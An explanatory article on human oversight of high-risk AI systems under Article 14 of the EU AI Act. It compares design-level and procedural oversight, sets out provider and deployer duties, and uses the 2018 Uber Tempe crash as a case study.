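# Design-level and procedural human oversight of high-risk AI systems

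## What the EU AI Act means by human oversight

Under the EU AI Act, human oversight means that people can follow what an AI system does while it is in use, understand its output, and disregard that output or stop the system when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires this only for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product requirements. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

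Article 14 lets a company provide human oversight through the design of its software, through procedures for the people who use it, or both. Many of the practical questions about the article come from this choice. Oversight built into the software could be a stop function or a screen that withholds a decision until someone approves it. A procedure could require users to review each output.

### High-risk systems and the people responsible for them

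The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text released for consultation in May 2026, describes two ways such a system can be classified as high-risk.

One way an AI system can be high-risk under the Act is if its use is listed in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the draft guidelines, gives the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs among its examples. According to the Commission's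 *Article 6* page, a system in these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, so many tools that score job candidates will remain high-risk.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on goods such as medical devices, lifts, toys and gas appliances. It qualifies if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law also requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check before sale that involves an outside body). The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. A component can qualify even if safety is not its purpose. The chapter on regulated products in the same European Commission draft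 describes software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance for efficiency. The software is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. Software that schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would lead only to discomfort or financial loss.

A company cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk class by having people review its work. According to Mondaq, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose the provider intends for the system. Human oversight is also one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

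The Act divides responsibility between two organisations, the provider and the deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the provider as generally the organisation that develops the technology or has it developed. The provider places the system on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its authority. The overseer is the person whose task is to watch the system in use and intervene when needed. The Act has no single word for this person, and refers instead to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". In the recruitment case, the provider is the software company, the deployer is the employer, and the overseer might be a recruiter who looks through the ranking. In the operating theatre, the provider would be the device manufacturer, the deployer would be the hospital, and the overseer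 would most likely be the surgeon.

A deployer can become a provider. According to Data Protection Report, this can happen when an employer uses a general-purpose AI tool to screen CVs, or when a company puts its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system. The employer must then also meet the design duty in Article 14, even if it designed very little of the system.

### The text of Article 14

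The wording below follows the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026.

The design duty is in Article 14(1), which requires high-risk systems to be designed, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A thorough review before release therefore does not satisfy the paragraph by itself, because someone must also be able to oversee the system in everyday use. The duty depends heavily on the word "effectively", but Article 14 sets no threshold or test for it.

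Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from using the system as intended and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have expected. For instance, an employer might treat a ranking as the final decision when the provider meant it as advice. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other product requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. It is therefore partly a backstop, and the overseer's job is demanding because it involves problems that the developers could not solve.

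Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and it sorts them into two types. The provider identifies both types before the system reaches the market. Point (a) covers measures that the provider also builds into the system before then, when technically feasible. Point (b) covers measures that are appropriate for the deployer to implement. For CV-sorting software, a built-in measure might be an approval gate that stops the software from sending a rejection until an authorised recruiter has approved it. A measure for the deployer might be an instruction that a recruiter read every rejected application, with a staffing plan that leaves time to do so.

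In both cases the provider must identify the measures, so it has to work out beforehand what deployers will need to do. On its face, the phrase "either one or both" lets a provider rely on deployer measures alone, provided that these are commensurate with the risk and that the system's design still permits effective oversight, as paragraph 1 requires. The two types correspond only roughly to design-level and procedural oversight, because a deployer may have to implement a technical measure.

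Paragraph 4 turns from the measures to the person. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants;
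- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three abilities (understanding, awareness and interpretation) are states of mind, which a provider can support through an interface and good instructions but cannot guarantee. The provision on automation bias covers awareness of the tendency, especially where a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, but does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it. The last two abilities are powers to act. A recruiter can override one output by moving a rejected candidate back onto the shortlist while the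 software keeps running, or stop the system by suspending the software halfway through a hiring round.

A safe state is a condition that a system enters when interrupted and in which it causes no unacceptable harm. For recruitment software, this may just be a paused queue. If a surgical robot stops with an instrument inside a patient, whether it is in a safe state depends on how its designers prepared for such an interruption.

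Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with other such data. One example is a camera that matches the faces of passers-by against a watch list. The wording of Annex III in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a door lock that checks an employee's face against her own staff record.

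Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person check, but only where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies to them. These are fields in which a mistaken match can do a person the most harm, and in which authorities have strong reasons to want the technology. If many member states use the exemption, the two-person check may cover only a small share of the cases it seems to have been written for.

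The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, help to interpret the text but create no duties of their own. According to Recital 73 (reproduced in full on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page), the Act requires the two-person check because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The recital also limits the burden of the check. The two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically.

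Recital 73 goes further than Article 14 on design. It says that, where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. For example, a surgical robot might be unable to move an instrument past a boundary fixed before the operation, whatever its software calculates. Such a limit works without anyone intervening during the operation, because people exercised their control when they set the boundary. Article 14 does not mention such constraints, though they fit easily among the built-in measures of paragraph 3. The recital also calls for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene, and for overseers with the competence, training and authority to do so. Providers have little control over that authority, which is one reason the Act places separate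 duties on deployers.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Discussions of oversight often use three terms that appear in neither Article 14 nor recital 73. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person acts on it, as when hiring software proposes rejections and a recruiter confirms each one. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. In that case, the software sends the rejections itself, and the recruiter monitors them and can stop the software. With a human in command, people control the use of the system as a whole, deciding whether, when and how to use it after considering its wider effects. For example, an employer might decide not to use the software for certain kinds of job, or to stop using it altogether.

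All three appear in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the Commission, published in April 2019. The group's definitions differed somewhat from current usage. It defined a human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which it considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Its definition of a human on the loop covered both intervention during the system's design and monitoring of its operation. The group also proposed that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

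The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence turned these ideas into four examples of what a law might require. In the first, a refusal of social security benefits takes effect only after a human has reviewed and validated it. In the second, an AI system rejects a credit card application immediately, but a human can review the decision afterwards. The other two concern a driverless car. A person can stop the car with a button or a procedure if they judge that it is driving unsafely, and the car is designed to stop operating automatically when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable. The White Paper presented all four as forms of human oversight, although no human is involved when the low-visibility limit takes effect, and the credit card review is almost entirely an office procedure.

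The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) dates the Commission's proposal for the Act to 2021. The proposal already divided oversight measures into those that the provider builds in and those that it identifies for the organisation using the system. During the negotiations, legislators replaced the requirement that overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations with one that they "properly understand" the relevant ones. They also added the condition that a stopped system must halt in a safe state.

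The Act as adopted does not prescribe any one of the three arrangements for all high-risk systems. The power to decide against using a system in a particular situation partly resembles human in command, and the stop function suits a human on the loop. Only the two-person check in paragraph 5 requires a human in the loop. For high-risk systems not covered by that check, the provider must choose an arrangement based on risk, autonomy and context.

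### When the duty applies

As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and a year later to regulated products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its recitals explain that the dates were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

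| Type of high-risk system | Example | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list | CV-sorting software | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I | AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

The Act applies to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, selling a single unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its CV-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

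The amending regulation also changed how the oversight duty applies to some products. Machinery is now in a part of Annex I to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation will then contain the oversight duties for the maker of an AI-controlled factory robot, for example. For products that remain directly under the Act, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including those of Article 14, where the sector's own law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

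## How design-level oversight differs from procedural oversight

Design-level oversight depends on functions or constraints built into the AI system, such as a stop function or an approval gate. Procedural oversight depends on people following rules, such as a duty to review outputs, a staffing plan or a training requirement. The same safeguard can often take either form. For example, an employer can instruct its recruiters to approve every rejection, or it can use software that sends no rejection without an approval. When a recruiter is ill or in a hurry, rejections may go out unapproved if the employer relies on the instruction, but the software will still block them.

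### Four tests

The table gives the typical answer for each kind of oversight.

| Test | Design-level oversight | Procedural oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the measure, and when? | Whoever builds or configures the system, before it produces the output | Managers write the rule, and staff decide each time whether to carry it out |
| What happens if the overseer does nothing? | The system blocks the output, slows down or stops | The output takes effect |
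| Can the deployer skip it? | Only by altering or bypassing the system | Yes, by leaving the task undone |
| What evidence proves that it exists? | A trial on the system itself | Documents for the rule, and records of conduct for its use |

Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had both design-level and procedural limits. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined them after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an operator could start the self-driving system only on a route the company had already mapped. Before the car left the mapped area, the system sounded an alert, and if the operator did not take over, it began to slow the car. Uber also ruled out testing in heavy rain or snow, but it relied on the operators to observe that limit.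 An inspector could check the route limit by trying to start the system on an unmapped street, but would have to check the weather limit by comparing trip records with the weather on each day.

The tests sometimes give different results for the same measure, usually because one part of it is built into the system and another is left to people. An assessor should judge the two parts separately. For example, a stop function is part of the system and the deployer cannot easily remove it, but the system keeps running unless someone activates it. The function is design-level oversight, while watching for when to use it is procedural.

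### Where the Act draws its line

Article 14(3) separates measures the provider builds into the system, in point (a), from measures left to the deployer, in point (b). Because this distinction depends on who implements a measure, point (a) can include procedural measures and point (b) can include design-level ones.

Suppose an employer's IT department connects the CV-sorting software to the company's email system and adds an approval gate there, as the provider recommended. The gate belongs under point (b), but it meets every test for design-level oversight. Conversely, a provider might build in an on-screen message reminding recruiters to read each application. The message belongs under point (a), but it is really an instruction and has no effect on a recruiter who ignores it.

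The Act's division helps to settle who must do what, but it is a poor guide to how much of the oversight depends on people's diligence, which a regulator would also want to know. A provider could list many measures under point (a) and still leave most of the oversight to the deployer's staff. Whether the Act legally ranks built-in measures above the others is a separate question.

### Two similar distinctions

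*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the architecture of oversight from its process, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one between design and procedure. The architecture is static and consists of the oversight task, the people assigned to it, any technology that supports them, and the organisation's rules and responsibilities. The process takes place over time, as the overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary.

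Architecture and process can each include both design-level and procedural elements. Staff and office rules belong to the architecture, and software can support every step of the process. One of the paper's examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The architecture there includes software that records diagnoses for later audit, which is design-level, and the time that the hospital sets aside for reviewing the tool's results, which is procedural. The process also combines the two, since a radiologist who overrides the tool needs both a function for changing its report and the judgement to see that the report is wrong.

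*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) redefines the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop by their causal roles. It calls a human in the loop constitutive, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person. It calls a human on the loop corrective, because that person can only prevent, change or override what the process does by default. The paper compares the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. Software that acts only once a person approves has a gate, while software that acts unless a person vetoes within a set time has a switch, even though the person may see the same screen in both cases.

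This taxonomy is a more exact version of the test about inaction. Both constitutive and corrective oversight can be design-level or procedural. An approval gate in software makes the recruiter's contribution constitutive by design. An office rule that no rejection letter may go out without a signature does the same by procedure, but only as long as whoever posts the letters obeys it. Among corrective measures, a stop function is design-level and a weekly audit is procedural.

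Baum and Laux also argue that human oversight in the sense of Article 14 is always corrective. In their view, a person who must click "approve" for every decision is a working part of the process, and becomes an overseer only when prepared and able to monitor it from outside and intervene. This is a useful warning against treating every approval as oversight. It is hard to reconcile with the Act's two-person check in Article 14(5), which puts people in the loop under the heading of human oversight, but Baum and Laux do not claim to be interpreting the Act's own terms.

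### Four hard cases

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) can be applied through procedure or built into the system's design. A police force could adopt a standing order that two officers must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, an officer working alone can ignore the order, and a form with two signatures does not prove that two people examined the match. The force could instead use software that releases an alert to patrols only after two accounts have confirmed the match. An inspector can test this by trying to release an alert with one account.

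The software can verify only that two accounts responded. Officers might share a password, or the second officer might copy the first. The designers can prevent copying by hiding the first answer until the second arrives, but the force will still need a rule against sharing passwords. Both officers have to see the faces to compare them, and the software cannot prevent either from then stopping the person without confirming the match. Adding a second overseer could also diffuse responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues found when they worked through a hiring example with two formally designated overseers.

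A confirmation box raises a different difficulty because it counts as design-level oversight but guarantees only a click. Suppose that recruitment software displays "Confirm rejection?" and sends nothing until the recruiter clicks. The box gives the design-level answer to all four tests, and Baum and Laux likewise count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes. But reading the application first is a procedural duty, and a recruiter can work through a long queue of boxes without doing it. A trial of the software would prove that nobody can send a rejection without clicking, but an assessor would need evidence of how recruiters use the box to establish that anyone reviews the rejections.

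Some systems refer only certain cases to a person. For example, recruitment software might reject low-scoring applicants automatically but send anyone within ten points of the pass mark to a recruiter. If the employer can reduce this margin to zero, it can end the review without changing the code. The provider built the referral function, but the employer decides how much review takes place, so this part of the measure is procedural. If the provider fixed a minimum margin of, say, five points, that minimum would be design-level, and any wider margin would remain the employer's choice.

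Choosing a threshold can be a form of oversight. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in an automated car, which happens too quickly for a driver to correct. The driver might be able to adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within legal limits. They call this anticipatory involvement, because the person shapes a series of future decisions instead of intervening in one. Changing a threshold can therefore matter more than many individual overrides, and an assessor would want a record of who changed it, when and why.

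The last case is a stop function that nobody is assigned to use. The provider has built it, the deployer cannot remove it, and a trial shows that it works. But if the deployer assigns no one to watch the system, it will keep running through a failure that any attentive person would have noticed, so the deployer has a design-level measure but no human oversight. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, which requires an organisation to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

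A provider could reduce the problem of absent overseers by designing the system to halt unless someone regularly confirms that they are present. Many trains have a similar device for the driver. If the overseer is absent, the system stops and the deployer will notice. However, a person can press a button without paying attention, and some systems cannot safely halt at short notice.

### The argument for preferring design

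Safety engineers apply protective measures in an established order, which the international machinery standard ISO 12100 sets out in three steps. Designers first make the machine as safe as they can. They then add safeguards against the hazards that remain, and finally give users warnings and instructions about whatever risk is left. The maker of a cutting machine would first try to keep hands away from the blade altogether, then fit a guard, and only then print a warning in the manual.

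Approval gates and stop functions correspond roughly to the safeguards in this order, and review duties to the instructions. The order therefore puts design-level oversight above procedural oversight, and removing a hazard above both. For example, an employer that lets its software rank candidates but never reject them has less need for an approval gate for rejections.

Extending this order from machines to AI oversight requires three premises: built-in measures are more reliable than people, the maker is best placed to control the risk, and those who have control should bear responsibility. The crash in Tempe provides evidence for each premise and for the objections.

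On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that the self-driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system disregarded her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

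The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for the next second in case of a false alarm. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

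#### Reliability

One premise is that a measure is more reliable the less it depends on a person doing the right thing at the right moment. Uber's written procedures in Tempe banned phones and required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash before it occurred.

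The NTSB did not regard her lapse as unusual. It cited research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. An overseer can therefore become less attentive as the system improves.

Uber had also reversed the safety-engineering order. The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both during self-driving tests because Volvo's radars and its own might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second operator from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. After these decisions, much of the protection in an emergency depended on one person following an instruction to keep watching. Volvo's simulations suggested that, with those systems on, the car might have prevented the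 crash or made it less severe.

One objection to design-level oversight is that it fixes the maker's assumptions in the system. Uber built in the one-second braking delay because it judged false alarms a serious danger and expected an attentive operator to handle real emergencies. The software applied that judgement on a night when it was wrong. Uber's software for predicting people's movements also did not treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's likely aim. Software applies a mistaken rule whenever its conditions arise, which makes the error more regular than a person's occasional failure to follow a sound rule.

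This objection limits the advantage of design but does not cancel it. A built-in measure does what its designers specified more reliably than an instruction does. Whether it is also safer depends on whether the designers specified the right thing and, if they did not, whether someone can discover and correct the error.

#### Knowledge of the system

The next premise is that the provider is best placed to control the risk. It knows how its system fails and can correct a fault once for every customer, whereas if it only issues an instruction, each deployer has to manage the fault every day. After the crash, for example, Uber revised its software to keep track of an object's movements even when the classification changed, and to predict that a pedestrian could cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, which the NTSB reported, the revised software identified the woman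 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

However, a maker cannot foresee every local context. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training had included motorised dummies that simulated such pedestrians. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operators therefore knew about a common hazard that the software was poorly equipped to handle, even though Uber both employed them and wrote the software.

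The gap is likely to be wider under the AI Act, where the provider and the deployer are often separate companies. The developer of a recruitment tool may not know that a particular hospital hires many nurses from a college whose certificates the software misreads, but a recruiter at the hospital would soon notice. Procedural oversight lets this kind of knowledge inform the system's decisions if the recruiter can override the ranking and report the fault to the provider. It can therefore improve the design as well as make up for its weaknesses.

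#### Responsibility and control

The remaining premise is that, in fairness, responsibility should lie with those who have control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when it doesn't. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they could do little to control, which protects the technology's reputation.

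One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They did this partly because the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level and the available readings were misleading. The designers and the plant's managers had more influence over these conditions than the operators but received less of the blame.

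Elish sees signs of the same pattern in Tempe. In the days after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could still be charged. If procedures make people answerable for failures that the design gives them little chance to prevent, the designers should take on more of the work. Sometimes this means removing the overseer's task. Elish notes that Google's self-driving programme changed its focus after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does nearly all the driving and a person must take over in the hardest moments.

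The operator in Tempe fits the concept only in part, because she had more control than the word "crumple" suggests. Elish wrote before the final accident report, when it was still possible that the operator had been looking at the car's own touchscreen. The NTSB later established that she had not been using it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

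But the investigators also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and weak measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber shared responsibility with the operator, who was watching a television show, because it had given a single person a task that people are known to perform badly and had seldom checked how she performed it.

Oversight built into a system's design still requires staff with time and authority. An approval gate needs an approver, and a stop function needs someone who may stop the system without asking permission. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power to do so. They also point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting a system's output quickly. An approval gate can make these problems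 worse because it records a named person beside every decision, including those the person had no time to examine. The gate then helps create a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

#### Oversight as an empty form

Before the Act, Koulu (2020) made a more basic criticism in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, which examined human oversight in EU policy on automated legal decision-making. She argued that oversight attracts lawmakers because it is a procedural safeguard that is easy to implement and observe. She warned that, without awareness of its limits, oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that serves to justify the use of algorithms while failing to protect fundamental rights.

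An inspector can see a signed policy, a staff rota or a training certificate within minutes, but none of them shows that an overseer would catch a wrongful rejection. Koulu criticises procedure, but the same criticism applies to a confirmation box that everyone clicks through. The box may even be a more persuasive justification, because the provider can prove that it works.

The case for design-level oversight is strongest when a measure must operate every time and the system's maker can specify it correctly in advance. In a hiring system, a rule that no rejection is sent without a recruiter's approval meets both conditions. Deciding whether a particular rejection is fair does not, because it requires judgement and local knowledge. Software can only give the recruiter the information and time to decide well.

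Uber's changes after the crash combined the two kinds of oversight. Alongside the new software, it kept the Volvo's emergency braking active, put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a new monitoring system with a camera facing the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the system sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The earlier cameras helped only if a supervisor chose to watch the recordings. The new system warns the operator without waiting for a supervisor, who must still examine the video and decide whether to act.

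## What EU rules expect of providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so. The provider's duties are in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 72, and most of the deployer's are in Article 26. The amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties but, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

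| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing measures | Identifies them from its risk analysis (Articles 9 and 14) | Organises staff to carry out the measures left to it (Article 26) |
| Explaining them | Describes them in the technical documentation and the instructions for use (Articles 11 and 13) | Uses the system according to the instructions (Article 26) |
| Keeping records | Builds in automatic logging (Article 12) | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) |
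| Watching the system in use | Collects and analyses data on its performance (Article 72) | Monitors its operation, reports risks and suspends use if necessary (Article 26) |

### The provider's duties

The provider should base its oversight measures on its risk management. Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. It revises the analysis as it receives data from systems in use.

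For CV-sorting software, one risk might be that it misreads foreign qualifications. A foreseeable misuse might be that hurried recruiters reject everyone below a certain rank without reading the applications. These problems need different measures. A recruiter can notice a misread certificate if the screen shows it beside the score, while a limit on bulk rejections would do more to prevent recruiters from rejecting applications unread.

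Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. If recruiters are afraid to contradict a manager who trusts the software, for example, the provider can do little about it, and it is mainly up to the employer to address the problem.

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. The provider would be expected to explain here why it built in one measure and left another to the deployer. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. It is meant for the authorities and any outside body that checks the system, and customers have no general right to see it.

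Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to collect and interpret its logs. These instructions matter a great deal for procedural oversight because the deployer's duties refer to them. If the provider decides that a recruiter should read every rejected application but omits this from the instructions, the employer may never learn of the measure.

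After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance, some of it from deployers, and to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14, so the provider should check how oversight works in practice as well as whether the software's scores remain accurate. If records from many employers show that recruiters almost never depart from the ranking, the provider would need to find out whether the ranking is very good or the recruiters have stopped checking it.

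Some providers know too little about their own systems to do all this well. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose AI model to extract information from CVs, score candidates and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but the model's developer holds some of the technical information needed to prove it. Punzi and colleagues argue that this missing information also makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system meaningfully.

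Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of guiding questions for providers. A provider can use the list to discover that it lacks a fact about the model, but the list gives it no way to make the model's developer disclose that fact. The researchers illustrated the questions with a simplified example and left empirical evaluation to later work, so their warning about deployers is a prediction based on reasoning rather than observation.

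### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. A recruiter who understands the software may still be unable to oversee it if she needs a manager's permission each time she moves a rejected candidate back onto the shortlist. The article does not define support, but an overseer without time to examine the output can hardly be said to have it.

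The deployer must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. This duty gives legal force to the measures that Article 14(3)(b) leaves to the deployer. Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise its staff and resources to implement them. For example, if the instructions call for a recruiter to read every rejected application, the employer can decide which recruiter does so and when, but it must still have every one read.

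The deployer must monitor the system while it is in use, following the instructions. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules). This duty complements the provider's stop function by making the deployer responsible for deciding to halt the system. The deployer must also immediately report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

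Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score people's credit, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will implement human oversight. They must do this before they first use the system.

None of these duties requires a deployer to measure how well its overseers perform. An employer could appoint trained recruiters, give them authority and monitor the software without finding out how many wrongful rejections the recruiters catch.

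### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on the provider's duties under Article 25 by substantially modifying a high-risk system already on the market, as well as by rebranding one or adapting a general-purpose tool. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

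Suppose an employer hires a contractor to remove the approval gate from its CV-sorting software so that rejections can go out overnight. If the provider relied on that gate to satisfy Article 14, removing it affects compliance and makes the employer the provider of the modified system. The employer then needs its own risk analysis, technical documentation and conformity assessment. An employer that only changes a setting within the limits the provider planned for remains a deployer. Because the provider decides which settings its original assessment covers, it has some influence over who is responsible for later changes.

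The original provider is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must normally cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

Developers of general-purpose tools cannot avoid a provider's duties merely by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, a tool's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the developer presents the tool as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A developer whose advertisements show its chatbot ranking job applicants would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, even if its terms of service prohibit that use. The Commission is preparing separate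 guidelines on Article 25.

### Whether built-in measures take priority

Suppose a provider could easily build an approval gate into its CV-sorting software, but instead it writes in the instructions that a recruiter must approve every rejection. Whether the Act allows this depends on whether it ranks built-in measures above those left to the deployer.

The phrase "either one or both" in Article 14(3) suggests that providers are free to choose either type of measure or both. The words "when technically feasible" appear only in the point on built-in measures. They may excuse a provider from building in infeasible measures without requiring it to build in every feasible one.

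The argument that built-in measures take priority starts from the same words. If a provider could always choose to leave oversight to the deployer, it would never need an excuse for failing to build a measure in. The phrase makes more sense if the Act expects providers to build in whatever measures they feasibly can and to rely on deployers for the rest.

Article 9(5) gives this reading more support. It requires the provider to do three things when it selects risk management measures:

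- eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible;
- where appropriate, adopt mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
- give deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training.

These resemble the steps of ISO 12100. If the list is a ranking, an instruction to approve every rejection comes last, because it is only information for deployers.

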